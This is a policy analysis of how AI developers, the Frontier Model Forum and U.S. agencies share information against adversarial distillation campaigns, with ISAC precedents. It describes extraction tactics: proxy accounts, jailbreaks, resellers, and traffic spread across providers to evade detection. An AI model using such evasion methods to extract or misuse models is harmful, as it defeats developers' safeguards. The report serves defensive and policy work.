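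In the hearing transcript *House Subcommittee on Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Protection Hosts Hearing on AI Security* (Hendrix, 2026), Meserole told Representative Vince Fong that the information needed to counter distillation was spread across many companies. He said the Forum had taken "a fairly conservative approach" to antitrust law even in discussing how to identify distillation, and added, "We have not had a conversation about how to counter it". Forum members were cautious because rivals who agree on which customers to refuse may be breaking competition law. When the subcommittee's chairman, Andy Ogles, returned to the subject, Meserole said that current guidance was unclear about what companies may do.

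This fits Bloomberg's report, which described sharing to detect distillation, and shows how little the exchange had covered two months later. In the three-provider example, A's warning about the instruction counts as identification. If B then asked A to wait a day before banning anyone, so that C could finish searching its records, they would be discussing how to counter the campaign. By Meserole's account, the Forum's members hadn't had such a discussion. Each company had to ban accounts on its own schedule, while the operators' software was built to move traffic elsewhere as soon as one route closed.

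Meserole spoke only for the Forum, so two members may have gone further in private. A company can also act against distillers without consulting its rivals. At the same hearing, Sandra Joyce, who leads Google's threat intelligence group, described how Google took down the IPIDEA residential proxy network in January. The takedown disrupted more than 500 groups that had used the network to hide their location or to distill models. Joyce wanted intelligence sharing to lead to more such disruption. Extraction through residential proxies continued after the takedown, including in Alibaba's campaign against Claude, which began in April.

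Meserole also estimated that foreign models now matched American ones after four to six months, down from 12 to 18, and thought this was connected to the large distillation industry that had grown up over the same period. The two are probably connected, but the timing alone can't show how much of the change came from distillation, and Toner considers extraction unlikely to be the main reason that Chinese developers keep up. The House Committee on Homeland Security's summary of the hearing, *AI, Cybersecurity Leaders Stress the Need for US Leadership* (2026), quotes the estimate but omits the remarks on antitrust that followed it.

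RANE's *Anthropic accuses Alibaba of more distillation attacks* (2026) describes a June 10 letter in which Anthropic also asked two U.S. senators for clearer antitrust rules, so that American developers could share information about both detecting and preventing extraction.

### Who is outside

To join the Forum, a company must show that it can develop or deploy frontier models at scale, that it has a record of attention to safety, and that it intends to contribute. All six members are American, and only members take part in the exchange.

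The most obvious large developer missing from the Forum is SpaceXAI, which makes Grok. NSA, CISA and FBI listed Grok beside Claude, GPT and Gemini among the models that Chinese companies had targeted. The four developers of these models could compare records in six pairs, but without SpaceXAI only three pairs remain. A customer who uses Claude, GPT and Grok can collect only two flags inside the Forum. By the earlier calculation, two flags make the chance of hostility 45 percent, and a third, independent flag from SpaceXAI would raise it to 99 percent. SpaceXAI also loses, because the Forum doesn't warn it when a member's bans push an operator towards Grok.

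Leaving out smaller developers and developers outside the United States probably does less harm. Distillers want to learn from the strongest model they can reach, and the agencies found that these operators were trying to copy the best abilities of each American model. A smaller company's model is a poorer substitute, though the company may still have useful evidence if operators test their methods on its model first.

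The absence of resellers and routing services is a more serious gap. The agencies found that Chinese companies spread requests over several routes so that nobody could detect the whole campaign at a single point, and a routing service may know who the customer is when the developer doesn't. Amazon, Google and Microsoft are members and run large cloud platforms, but this only partly closes the gap, because signing the Forum's agreement doesn't release Amazon from its promise to keep cloud customers' prompts and answers from the model's developer.

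If the exchange admitted every reseller, a warning could reach the operator of an extraction campaign the same day, because some resellers carry extraction traffic and earn money from it. The Forum argues that sharing depends heavily on trust and quickly loses its value if participants fear it will put them at a competitive disadvantage. A member could instead ask a particular reseller about specific requests, which would reveal much less than giving it full access to the exchange.

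In February 2026 the Forum planned to try voluntary sharing with non-members, "starting with other frontier AI companies". In May it was still working on this and exploring ways to share with government. Meserole called the arrangement a "side agreement", which suggests a developer could sign it without joining the Forum. That might suit a company that wants the warnings but not the rest of the Forum's work.

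As of September 10, the Frontier Model Forum's *Publications* page listed no new member since Amazon and Meta, and nothing on information sharing after Meserole's testimony. Later that month OpenAI disclosed that it had passed information about its July campaign to the Forum, so at least one member was using it to warn others about a specific extraction method. *Bipartisan bill would develop federal guidance for distillation attacks* (Johnson, 2026) reports that in October members of both parties proposed federal guidance on such attacks from the National Institute of Standards and Technology. The institute writes technical standards and doesn't enforce competition law, so its guidance could help companies recognise a campaign but couldn't by itself settle what they may agree to do in response.

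## What government agencies contribute and receive

A developer's records show which accounts sent which prompts, but not who paid the people behind the accounts or which model was trained on the answers. Government agencies can sometimes find out, because they can force banks and hosting companies to hand over records and can collect intelligence abroad. But they do not routinely see the prompts, so they depend on developers for them.

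### What each side has to offer

Companies can give agencies logs and attributions. According to Just Security, for example, OpenAI disclosed that DeepSeek employees had written code to collect the outputs of American models automatically and had hidden behind third-party routers. Investigators can also use the logs as leads. In the three-provider example, a dozen payment cards link hostile accounts at A and B. Neither company can compel the issuing banks to identify the cardholders, but the FBI can with a subpoena, although a bank in China would be unlikely to comply.

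Agencies can offer foreign intelligence, declassified findings, criminal investigation and public accusation. Four of them matter most here, and they have very different powers.

The National Security Agency (NSA) intercepts foreign communications and helps protect American systems. Its AI Security Center works with AI developers. In June 2026 the president told the NSA and the heads of defence, energy and intelligence to form partnerships with willing companies within 120 days, by around the start of October, to protect the most advanced American AI, including from "malicious distillation attacks". *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) allows the partners to share threat intelligence, attack models together to find weaknesses, vet staff and give the kind of technical support that defence contractors receive. The order does not require the agencies to announce which companies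 joined, so outsiders may never learn whether the agencies met the deadline.

The FBI investigates crimes and foreign spying inside the United States. It can get search warrants, seize servers and build cases for prosecutors. Another presidential order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, directed the Attorney General on June 2 to prioritise cases under identity fraud, computer intrusion and wire fraud laws. The order was written for people who use AI to break into computers, but distillers usually open accounts under false names and pay for answers, which looks more like wire fraud than computer intrusion. Defendants in China rarely appear in American courts, so the practical gains would be seizing a reseller's servers or obtaining an indictment that puts evidence on the public record.

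*Trump memo pushes national-security agencies to move faster on AI* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reported that the president directed the FBI and the Office of the Director of National Intelligence to build "deep, proactive" relationships with frontier AI companies. In the memorandum, that phrase is about getting the best models to national security staff quickly. The 120-day partnerships are better evidence of cooperation against distillation.

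CISA helps defend civilian government networks and critical infrastructure, collects reports from companies and publishes warnings. It does not gather foreign intelligence or conduct criminal investigations. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), in the Commerce Department, tests models and works on standards. In September 2025 it published an evaluation of DeepSeek's models, which it found far easier to jailbreak than American ones. Such tests can show that a suspected copy lacks the original model's safeguards, but not where the copy got its abilities.

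The June 2 order also created an AI cybersecurity clearinghouse, led by the Treasury with the NSA and CISA, to find flaws in ordinary software and coordinate the fixes. It isn't a place to report model extraction.

### How CISA handles a report

The clearest public account of what happens to a company's report is CISA's *AI Cybersecurity Collaboration Playbook* (2025), which the agency issued that January for its Joint Cyber Defense Collaborative (JCDC), a standing partnership between agencies and companies. Sharing is voluntary. If provider A reported the suspicious instruction from the earlier example, the process would run roughly like this:

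1. A emails the report to the JCDC or submits it through an encrypted web form. CISA has a checklist but accepts incomplete reports.
2. CISA staff triage the report, which means deciding how much attention it needs.
3. Analysts check it, combine it with other reports and remove details that would identify A.
4. They enrich it with what CISA already knows. They might find, for instance, that the same proxy addresses had appeared in a hacking case.
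5. CISA decides what to do. It can warn other companies, notify victims, share detection tools or work with partners on disrupting the attacker's infrastructure. If the case needs it, CISA also brings JCDC partners together to compare analysis.
6. CISA circulates or publishes the result, within the limits of the Traffic Light Protocol label.

Steps 3 and 4 could help A a lot, because that is when someone first looks at several providers' evidence together. But they work only if B and C have also reported.

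Parts of the checklist suit extraction campaigns. It includes questions about whether the sender obtained the information directly, how confident the sender is, and which MITRE ATLAS techniques the attacker used, as well as a request for the hostile prompt and the model's response. Other questions concern conventional hacking, such as changes to file extensions and movement between machines inside a network. The checklist has no line for the payment details that link accounts or for the ability the attacker was trying to copy, so the sender would have to add these.

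A's report also fits poorly within the playbook's scope, which covers AI cybersecurity incidents and vulnerabilities but not AI safety. The people who sent the instruction had working, paid accounts. Federal law protects what A sends only if it counts as a cyber threat indicator or a defensive measure. The later section on the 2015 Act discusses whether it does. CISA's fact sheet on the playbook sets no deadlines for the steps and includes no commitment to reply to A.

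### The April 2026 memorandum

Michael Kratsios, who runs the White House's science and technology office, sent federal departments and agencies a memorandum on adversarial distillation on April 23, 2026. Bloomberg Government's *US Seeks to Halt US AI Model ‘Exploitation’ by Chinese Rivals* (2026) described it as the first major US response to AI companies' complaints. Without naming any company, Kratsios wrote that foreign entities, mainly in China, were using tens of thousands of proxy accounts and jailbreaks to extract American models' abilities. According to Defense One's *China has ‘deliberate, industrial-scale campaigns’ to steal US AI models* (2026), he also wrote that the resulting models don't match the originals' full performance but appear comparable on some benchmarks at a fraction of the cost.

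Digital Policy Alert's *White House Office of Science and Technology Policy issued memorandum* (2026) lists four commitments. The right-hand column shows the main public steps towards each.

| Commitment | What followed |
| --- | --- |
| Share information with American AI companies about the attempts, tactics and actors | The June order for NSA partnerships, then the September advisory |
| Enable companies to coordinate better against the attacks | The advisory's recommendation that they share intelligence |
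| Develop best practices with industry | The advisory's countermeasures, and the October bill that would have the standards institute write guidance |
| Explore ways to hold foreign actors accountable | Diplomatic warnings in April and a threat of sanctions in July |

The government moved fastest on the last of these. By April 24 the State Department had told its diplomats to warn other governments about extraction by DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, according to Just Security's *From Diagnosis to Deterrence* (2026). A separate message had gone to Beijing, according to the cable as quoted by the Express Tribune (2026). Anthropic had named the same three companies in February, which suggests, but doesn't prove, that the diplomats were passing on a developer's attribution. In July, after Moonshot released its Kimi K3 model, American officials threatened investigations and sanctions against Chinese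 AI companies.

There is less evidence of action on the promise to help companies coordinate than on the others. The Forum's members lacked a clear statement of what antitrust law lets rivals agree on, and Meserole was still asking for one six weeks after the memorandum. The Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission enforce that law, and Kratsios's office doesn't, so its recommendation to share intelligence doesn't settle whether sharing is legal. ASIS International's *U.S. Government Claims China is Engaged in ‘Industrial-Scale Campaign’* reports that the White House did not answer when the association's magazine asked for more detail about its work with the private sector.

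### The September accusations

The NSA, CISA and the FBI published their advisory 138 days after the memorandum, on September 8. They accused six companies of extracting "billions of tokens" over millions of exchanges since at least late 2024, "likely with Chinese government awareness".

| Company | Period | American models listed | Detail the agencies give |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| DeepSeek | Late 2024 to mid-2025 | 12 versions of Claude, Gemini, GPT and Grok | Training data for R1 and V3, covering law, writing, question answering and agent tasks |
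| Moonshot AI | Since at least mid-2025 | 18 entries from the same four families | GPT-4o data went into Kimi K2 and Claude Fable 5 data into Kimi K3 |
| Alibaba | Late 2025 | Claude 4 models and GPT-5 | Coding, customer-service dialogue and image creation |
| MiniMax | Late 2025 | Claude and Gemini models | Reasoning and coding for its M2 model |
| StepFun | Late 2025 to early 2026 | Claude 4 models and GPT-5 models up to GPT-5.2 | Coding and agent tasks for its Step 4 model |
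| Z.AI | By mid-2026 | GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus | Billions of tokens |

The agencies recommended three immediate steps for American AI companies. The first was to detect suspicious prompts, accounts and networks, using the signs described earlier. The second was to subtly alter answers to suspected distillers, to make the campaigns less useful. The third was to share intelligence across organisations, correlating activity at model developers, cloud platforms and routing services, which the agencies call API aggregators.

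That last step is the government's clearest endorsement of pooling records, and it extends well beyond the Forum's six members. It also asks companies to cooperate with aggregators, which the agencies blame because the campaigns run partly through them. The recommendation doesn't specify who would correlate the records, but an agency that receives reports from every developer, including SpaceXAI, is better placed to do so than any one company.

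### Checking the evidence

SecureWorld called the advisory the government's most detailed public account of the problem. Most of the detail is in lists of models. The passages on DeepSeek and Moonshot contain a single footnote, which cites DeepSeek's technical report for a training cost of $5.6 million. The agencies call that figure misleading because it leaves out the cost of distilled data. In that report, DeepSeek explains that the figure covers only the final training run and not earlier research.

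Readers can check the lists against the models' release dates. DeepSeek released V3 on December 26, 2024, and R1 on January 20, 2025. The agencies wrote that DeepSeek distilled the following models between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train V3 and R1.

| Model on DeepSeek's list | Public release | Out before R1? | Out by the end of June 2025? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | Yes | Yes |
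| GPT-4o | May 2024 | Yes | Yes |
| Claude 3.7 | February 2025 | No | Yes |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro and Flash previews | April 2025 | No | Yes |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | May 2025 | No | Yes |
| Grok 4 | July 2025 | No | No |
| Claude Opus 4.1 and GPT-5 | August 2025 | No | No |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | September 2025 | No | No |

The list also includes "GPT-4 Mini" and "GPT-4 Nano", names OpenAI never used. The agencies may have meant GPT-4o mini, or the GPT-4.1 mini and nano models released in April 2025.

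Eight of the twelve models came out after R1, and four came out after June 2025. "Mid-2025" might include August, but not September 29, when Anthropic released Claude Sonnet 4.5. The most likely explanation is that the end date is wrong. DeepSeek kept releasing updates under the V3 name until December 2025, and every model on the list could have contributed to one of those updates. If so, the agencies had real information but described it carelessly.

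The mistake still weakens the accusation that drew the most attention. On the dates, only GPT-4, GPT-4o and perhaps a smaller sibling could have contributed to the original R1, and none of them was a reasoning model. OpenAI's o1, the leading reasoning model while DeepSeek was building R1, isn't on the list. An ordinary model can write out its steps when asked, so GPT-4o's answers could have helped. When *Nature* published the R1 paper in September 2025, DeepSeek's researchers denied training the model on reasoning examples copied from OpenAI, and the advisory doesn't settle that dispute.

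Moonshot's list has smaller faults. It gives one Google model under two names, "Nano Banana" and "Gemini 2.5 Flash-Image". It also includes GPT-oss-20b, which OpenAI gives away under a licence that lets anyone train on its output, so nobody would need a fraudulent account to distill it.

The other dates fit the agencies' account better. GPT-5.2 came out in December 2025, within the period given for StepFun, and GPT-5.5 came out in April 2026, early enough for Z.AI to have used it. The list for MiniMax includes Gemini 3 Pro, which Google released about three weeks after MiniMax released M2. But the agencies wrote only that MiniMax had used the data to improve M2, which could mean a later version.

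The agencies also appear to have gone beyond what developers had told them. Anthropic's February disclosure covered three of the six companies, omitting StepFun, Alibaba and Z.AI. The advisory's passage on Alibaba is about late 2025, whereas the campaign Anthropic measured took place in spring 2026. The strongest sign is that the agencies matched particular data to particular models, such as GPT-4o data to Kimi K2. OpenAI couldn't tell from its logs what Moonshot did with the answers, so the agencies must have learned it from inside Moonshot, from something Moonshot or its staff published, or by inference from the model's behavior. They didn't explain which, and the three differ a great deal in reliability.

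Published research makes the second route plausible. In *Chinese Research Details Distillation for Military Use*, Cheung (2026) reviewed Chinese academic and industry papers from 2024 to 2026 and found that they describe distillation, including adversarial distillation, and the kinds of organisation doing it. The review came out in July, before the advisory, and uses public documents to provide independent support for the general accusation.

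The evidence is weakest for the claim that distillation is the "critical core" of these companies' development rather than a supplement. The agencies inferred this from the scale and sophistication of the campaigns. The scale shows that the companies wanted the data, but not how much worse their models would have been without it. "Billions of tokens" is also small compared with Lambert's estimate for Anthropic's February cases, though it could still rival the set of worked examples used to develop R1. The April memorandum more carefully described models that look comparable on selected tests.

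The agencies' judgement that the Chinese government was "likely" aware of the campaigns also needs careful reading. American intelligence analysts conventionally use "likely" for a probability of 55 to 80 percent. The agencies didn't explain the basis for the judgement where they made it, and knowing about the campaigns is much less than directing or supporting them. Beijing almost certainly knew after February 2026, when newspapers around the world reported the accusations, so the judgement is informative only about the earlier period.

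### China's replies

China has consistently rejected the allegations since spring. After the State Department's cable, the Chinese embassy in Washington called them groundless and a deliberate attack on China's AI industry, according to Dawn's *US State Department orders global warning about alleged AI theft by DeepSeek*. In July, the Commerce Ministry responded to the accusations about Kimi K3. CSET's *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter’s Question* summarises the ministry's statement as flatly denying that Chinese companies had distilled American models while arguing that distillation is widespread in both countries. Those two claims are compatible only if the denial is limited to unauthorised distillation.

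The ministry went further on September 9, accusing the United States of seeking to monopolize the AI industry and promising "resolute countermeasures" if Washington suppressed Chinese companies on the pretext of distillation (Associated Press, 2026). Foreign Ministry spokesperson Mao Ning attributed China's progress to technological self-reliance, according to The Next Web's *China rejects the US distillation advisory as unfounded accusations and smears*. Deccan Chronicle's *US Says Alibaba, DeepSeek Have 'Systematically' Siphoned AI Models* reported that none of the six companies immediately responded to requests for comment.

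These general denials do not answer the specific claims about fraudulent accounts. Some Chinese scholars have focused on American motives. A Fudan University commentary described the April memorandum as a sign of American unease about China's progress, especially its open-source models. Xiao Qian of the Centre for International Security and Strategy, writing about a House committee's April report on Chinese access to American technology, said such beliefs were shaping policy "whether fully substantiated or not". That description also fits the situation after September. American officials could narrow the dispute by publishing more of their evidence, but they have reasons not to.

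### What holds the exchange back

Suppose the NSA intercepts messages showing that a reseller in a third country manages hostile accounts at providers A, B and C. If it sends each provider a list and all the accounts disappear the same afternoon, the reseller may realise that someone is reading its messages. Intelligence agencies can partly address this problem with a tearline, a short passage at a lower classification that an analyst writes so that it can be separated from the secret report. The tearline might list the accounts and leave out how the agency found them.

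Developer A could then search for the accounts immediately, but it couldn't judge how reliable the tip was, and the tip might just repeat A's own earlier report to the FBI. An employee with a security clearance could read the full classified report but couldn't share its contents with the uncleared engineers who build the detectors.

Secrecy also affects accusations. Just Security points out that sanctions and export restrictions rest on records that hold up legally but that the public cannot see, often because they include classified intelligence. The Deterring American AI Model Theft Act, a House bill, would require the government to publish a list of attackers and submit a report to Congress. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved it 43–0 in April.

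The bill would also give developers a voluntary, confidential way to report extraction to the Commerce Department. IAPS's *AI Distillation Attacks* (2026) found that the bill doesn't expressly let the department share what it learns with other agencies, so a report might never reach the FBI or the NSA.

Companies have their own reasons to be wary of that channel. The Commerce Department runs export controls, so a developer reporting that a Chinese company had used its model through a reseller would be telling an export regulator about a failure to keep that company out. The report could also lead the department to put the Chinese company on its Entity List, which restricts exports to foreign organisations, and American cloud providers would then have to screen for that company and its affiliates. Meserole asked agencies to explain when they might have to disclose what companies tell them.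 Until they do, a cautious lawyer will advise sending less. Privacy law, which a later section covers, also limits what companies may send about customers.

Government agencies are also customers of AI developers, so an agency could be cancelling a developer's contracts while asking for its logs. The June national security memorandum directs agencies to end contracts with companies that repeatedly act against its policies, including the policy that no supplier should be able to switch off or restrict an AI system the military depends on. Agencies may grant exceptions for up to a year, and threat intelligence sharing is one permitted reason.

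Allied governments have so far played a small public role. The agencies called for information sharing that included allied nations, but only American agencies signed the September advisory. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre did co-author an advisory on hackers linked to the Chinese government. Allies may be reluctant to endorse evidence they can't inspect, or may see distillation as a commercial dispute between American and Chinese companies. The June memorandum orders the State Department to draw up a strategy for sharing intelligence findings on foreign AI with allies.

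Allied governments' help would matter most against intermediaries. American search warrants can't reach proxy services and resellers outside China, but local police could seize their servers or question their owners. Such services are widespread, according to ASIS International's account of the House committee's April report. Developers had copied and modified two public code repositories for relaying requests to American models about 11,000 times, and the top listings for unauthorised access to Claude on the Chinese shopping site Taobao showed 50,000 transactions. The investigators needed no secret sources for these findings, so American officials could share them with an allied government without declassifying anything.

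## How cybersecurity sharing centers work and what they have achieved

The information sharing and analysis centers (ISACs) that other industries use grew out of Presidential Decision Directive 63, which President Clinton signed in May 1998 to protect the systems behind essential services such as banking, electricity and water. Under the plan described in a white paper (Clinton Administration, 1998), officials would encourage the companies that ran these systems to create a center that would collect their reports, analyse them, remove sensitive details and pass the results to other companies and to a new warning center at the FBI. Companies would design the center, and membership would be voluntary. The white paper suggested borrowing ideas from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, and it gave the center no regulatory or police role.

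The white paper described a single center, but industries set up their own. IT-ISAC, the information technology industry's center, dates from 2000. The national council that links the centers includes 25 of them, according to an IT-ISAC brochure. The directive also called for studies of companies' liability when they share information, the legal obstacles to sharing, and the protection of trade secrets. In June 2026 Meserole was still asking Congress and federal agencies to clear up similar questions.

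### Inside a center

FS-ISAC serves banks and other financial firms. Suppose a member bank finds that someone is luring its staff to fake login pages. Under FS-ISAC's *Operating Rules*, its report would go through roughly these steps:

1. The bank submits what it knows through the center's web application, its chat platform or email.
2. Software confirms that the sender is a member, extracts the indicators (here, the addresses of the fake pages) and looks them up in earlier reports and outside databases.
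3. The center's analysts assess the report and prepare an alert.
4. Members receive the alert without the bank's name, unless the bank agrees to reveal it. The default label is TLP:AMBER.
5. Members with an automated feed also receive the indicators in STIX format and can load them straight into their security software.
6. If the bank gives permission, the center can pass the information to government agencies, still without naming the bank.

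FS-ISAC also receives warnings from government, and keeps two liaisons with CISA and two with a scheme run by Britain's National Cyber Security Centre. Financial regulators can't use its channels, except for authorised staff who need the information for purposes such as protecting the regulator's own systems. A bank would probably say less about a break-in if its supervisor were reading. AI developers have the same worry about reporting extraction to the Commerce Department, which enforces export controls.

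FS-ISAC also forbids members to use its forums to recommend a coordinated boycott of any vendor, and each member decides for itself how to respond to a warning. This hinders banks little, because one bank can block a fake login page without waiting for the others. The same rule would hinder AI developers more, because bans on extraction accounts work better when providers coordinate them.

The three best-known centers differ mainly in who belongs and who pays.

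| | FS-ISAC | IT-ISAC | MS-ISAC |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Members | Regulated financial firms and their trade associations | Private companies that make or supply information technology | State, local, tribal and territorial governments |
| Dues | Set by a firm's exposure to cyber risk | $3,000, $8,000 or $25,000 a year | Free until 2025, now based on a member's budget |
| Role of government | Liaison, with regulators shut out | Liaison, with public agencies unable to join | Governments are the members, and Washington used to pay |
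| Identity of the source | Hidden unless the source agrees | Hidden unless the source chooses otherwise | Much of the data comes from sensors on members' networks |

IT-ISAC gives members finer control over how their submissions are used. Under its *Membership Agreement*, a member can mark a submission for analysis only, which lets the center's staff look for patterns in it but not circulate it. The center makes everything else available to all members on equal terms, although it may delay or withhold information that could cause substantial harm.

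Dues are a small expense for a large company. FS-ISAC bases them on measures such as assets and revenue. *Become a Member*, from the retail and hospitality center RH-ISAC, lists fees from $550 for a company with revenue under $100 million to $44,000 for one with revenue above $20 billion. The staff time needed to prepare reports and act on alerts probably costs a large company more than the dues.

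### When the federal money stopped

MS-ISAC, which the nonprofit Center for Internet Security runs for state and local governments, was free to its members for more than 20 years because the federal government subsidised it. On March 6, 2025, the government cancelled funding for ten categories of its work, including threat analysis and incident response, according to the Center for Internet Security's *MS-ISAC Membership FAQ*. Route Fifty's *Federal funding runs out for cyber info-sharing center* (2025) reported that the cut was $10 million. The rest of the federal funding agreement ended that September, and CISA said it would support state and local governments through grants and free services instead.

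MS-ISAC began charging fees after it lost federal funding, and most members left. Membership fell from 18,574 on the day the funding ended to 5,618 by mid-June 2026, according to Cybersecurity Dive's *MS-ISAC enters uncertain new era after losing federal funding* (2026). More than half of the remaining members belonged because 15 states had bought membership for all their localities. Many governments couldn't afford the fee or had already fixed their budgets, so those that left didn't necessarily think the service was worthless. Kentucky, however, reviewed its options and decided that membership wasn't worth the money.

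The center's supply of data shrank much less than its membership. It still collects data from about 400,000 devices and nearly 1,100 network sensors, only slightly fewer than before. Most of the members that left had probably been receiving warnings without supplying much data. The center may still lose more sensors, because the Center for Internet Security let departing members keep services they had paid for until their contracts ran out.

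Losing the federal government's threat data may also have mattered less than losing its money. In 2024 the center's analysts dropped several federal sources that supplied mostly old or second-hand information. Those sources had provided over 35 percent of incoming data, but less than 2 percent of what they supplied was unique and shareable, according to the Center for Internet Security's *Impact of Federal Funding Cuts to the Value of MS-ISAC CTI*. It adds that most of the threat intelligence CISA sent to state and local governments had originally come from MS-ISAC. The organisation was trying to sell memberships at the time, so it had a reason to play down the loss. But if the account is right, members could have mistaken their own reports, coming back through CISA, for independent confirmation.

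### Automated Indicator Sharing

Human analysts take time to write an alert, and an attacker may have switched to a new network address before they finish. In 2016 CISA created Automated Indicator Sharing (AIS), a free, voluntary service that passes indicators between participants' computers as they arrive. Participants include companies, ISACs, and state and foreign governments. CISA distributes the indicators through three collections: one for federal agencies, one for all participants and one for organisations that sign a further agreement.

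The figures below come from *CISA Has Not Finalized Plans for Automated Cyber Threat Information Sharing* (2025), by the Office of Inspector General at the Department of Homeland Security (DHS), CISA's parent department. The last column also includes "defensive measures", such as techniques for blocking an attack.

| Year | Federal participants | Other participants | Indicators shared |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
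| 2017 | 33 | 155 | 1.7 million |
| 2018 | 33 | 219 | 4.4 million |
| 2019 | 45 | 223 | 4.6 million |
| 2020 | 52 | 252 | 12.0 million |
| 2021 | 21 | 129 | 9.9 million |
| 2022 | 18 | 117 | 0.8 million |
| 2023 | 17 | 71 | 1.1 million |
| 2024 | 18 | 87 | 10.3 million |

The volume of information shared was only weakly related to the number of participants. Half the participants left in 2021, but volume fell by only 18 percent. In 2022, participation fell by a tenth and volume by more than 90 percent.

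Most of the 2022 collapse came from one federal agency that had been sharing about 9 million indicators. When it stopped, the federal collection shrank by 99 percent. The Record, a cybersecurity news site, reported that the agency had cited unspecified security concerns. The recovery in 2024 also depended on a single participant, a security platform that joined in March and passed on its customers' data. It supplied 89 percent of the public collection and 83 percent of the federal one, which implies that all other participants together contributed only about 1.5 million indicators.

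The inspector general blamed the loss of participants partly on CISA's lack of a strategy for recruiting and keeping them. Poor outreach would explain why CISA didn't replace the participants it lost, but it doesn't explain as well why half of them left in one year.

Poor information quality may have contributed to the fall in sharing through CISA's Automated Indicator Sharing (AIS) programme after 2020. The DHS Office of Inspector General (2022) found that CISA had made limited progress in improving the information's quality during 2019 and 2020, even as volume rose to its 2020 peak. Inside Cybersecurity's *DHS Inspector General cites unresolved problems in info-sharing system* quotes the finding that the information "was not always adequate to identify and mitigate cyber threats". For the 2025 report, inspectors asked 135 participants for their views. The ten that replied, all private organisations,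 found AIS useful, but participants that had lost interest were probably less likely to answer.

AIS costs about $1 million a month to run, or roughly $114,000 a year for each of its 105 participants in 2024. Some participants are ISACs that can pass the indicators on, so the cost per organisation served is lower. CISA told the inspector general that it had no near-term plan to close AIS, even if the 2015 Act expired.

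### How good the shared data is

In *Leverage Existing ISACs to Share AI Threat Information*, its response to the 2025 proposal for an AI-ISAC, IT-ISAC argues that ISACs were once regarded as ineffective but have since proved their worth. Independent researchers have found less encouraging results, but they have mostly studied public lists, commercial products and open communities, because ISACs keep their exchanges private.

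*Reading the Tea Leaves* (Li, Dunn and colleagues, 2019) compared 47 lists of hostile network addresses and eight lists of malicious files over about eight months. The sources included public lists, paid services and Facebook ThreatExchange, a closed platform on which hundreds of companies shared threat data. The study sorted the address lists by type of threat. For malware, spam, botnets (networks of hijacked computers) and attacks on software flaws, more than 97 percent of the addresses appeared on only one list.

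They then tested how much the lists missed, using a network "telescope", a block of more than 16 million mostly unused internet addresses. Nobody has much reason to contact an unused address, so a machine that contacts many of them within minutes is almost certainly scanning the internet for targets. In three months the telescope recorded 20.7 million scanning addresses. All the lists of scanners combined contained less than 2 percent of them. Even of the scanners that had probed more than 10,000 of the telescope's addresses in a day, the lists contained only about 10 percent. Most of the lists typically added a scanner one to three days after the telescope recorded it.

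The lists also contained obvious mistakes. Twenty-one of the 47 included addresses of popular websites such as GitHub and Dropbox. A company that automatically blocked everything on those lists would have cut its own staff off from these sites.

Expensive threat intelligence services didn't overlap much either. *A different cup of TI?* (Bouwman, Griffioen and colleagues, 2020) compared two leading commercial services, of a kind that costs between $100,000 and $650,000 a year, on 22 hacking groups that both vendors claimed to track. The overlap averaged between 2.5 and 4 percent, depending on the type of indicator, even though the researchers counted an indicator as valid for almost a year, which made matches more likely. When both vendors listed the same indicator, one listed it about a month after the other on average. Interviews with 14 professionals who used such services suggested that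 buyers cared less about coverage than about saving their analysts' time.

Low overlap makes pooling more useful because each list adds entries that the others lack. However, it also means that a second list can confirm few of those entries. As calculated earlier, a customer flagged independently by two providers is far more likely to be hostile than one flagged once, but this helps only if both providers have records of the same customer. If their lists of suspects overlap by 3 percent, most suspects will never get a second flag. Lists of extraction operators may overlap more than lists of hackers, since the operators deliberately spread their requests over several providers, but nobody has published a measurement.

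Providers could also use the overlap between their lists to estimate how many extraction operators they have all missed, the same way biologists estimate fish populations. Suppose provider A identifies 40 operators, provider B identifies 30, and six are on both lists. B has found 15 percent of A's operators. If B is just as good at finding the operators that A missed, its 30 are about 15 percent of all operators, so there are about 200 in total. The two providers have found 64 of them and missed about 136.

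The estimate would be too low if some operators are so conspicuous that every provider catches them, and too high if many operators use only one provider. Even a rough figure would be more informative than anything the Forum has published about its exchange.

*Sharing cyber threat intelligence* (Jin, Kim and colleagues, 2024) analysed about 6 million STIX objects that ten public sources shared between 2014 and 2023. The sources shared an average of 2,063 unique objects a day, at a time when one testing institute was recording over 450,000 new malicious or unwanted programs daily. Web addresses often arrived in time to be useful, with about 72 percent appearing no later than the day they reached VirusTotal, a service that checks files and links against many antivirus products. Malware signatures came much later. The information was wrong in 19 percent of the entries that described an attacker.

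Jin and colleagues also found that only 0.09 percent of the indicators contained a detection rule that security software could run, although STIX has allowed such rules for years. Over half held their information as narrative text, which a person has to read and convert. Both findings matter for extraction, because a detection rule is the obvious way to send a prompt pattern in STIX.

The best evidence that sharing helps comes from a volunteer group, the COVID-19 Cyber Threat Coalition, whose 4,000 members tried to block websites that exploited the pandemic. *Helping hands* (Bouwman, Le Pochat and colleagues, 2022) found that the coalition mostly recycled existing industry data. The coalition automatically checked websites reported by members against VirusTotal before listing them, and many failed the check. This kept false alarms low but let in mainly sites that other defenders already knew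 about. Only 1.4 to 3.6 percent of the final list concerned COVID-19. Existing systems already covered just 25 percent of those sites when the coalition listed them, compared with 58 percent for the whole list.

The Forum could make the same mistake if it circulated a warning only after a second member had confirmed it. That would stop many false alarms but also hold back reports of new campaigns that only one provider had seen. It would be better to send the early report with a low confidence score and let each recipient decide how much weight to give it.

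### What carries over to extraction campaigns

AI developers can use the same labels, file formats and alerts without changes. IT-ISAC's analysis-only label might be even more useful to them. In the three-provider example, A and B could each give a neutral center the payment card details used by their hostile accounts, and the center's staff could look for matches without showing either company the other's list. Privacy law may still restrict what the companies can share.

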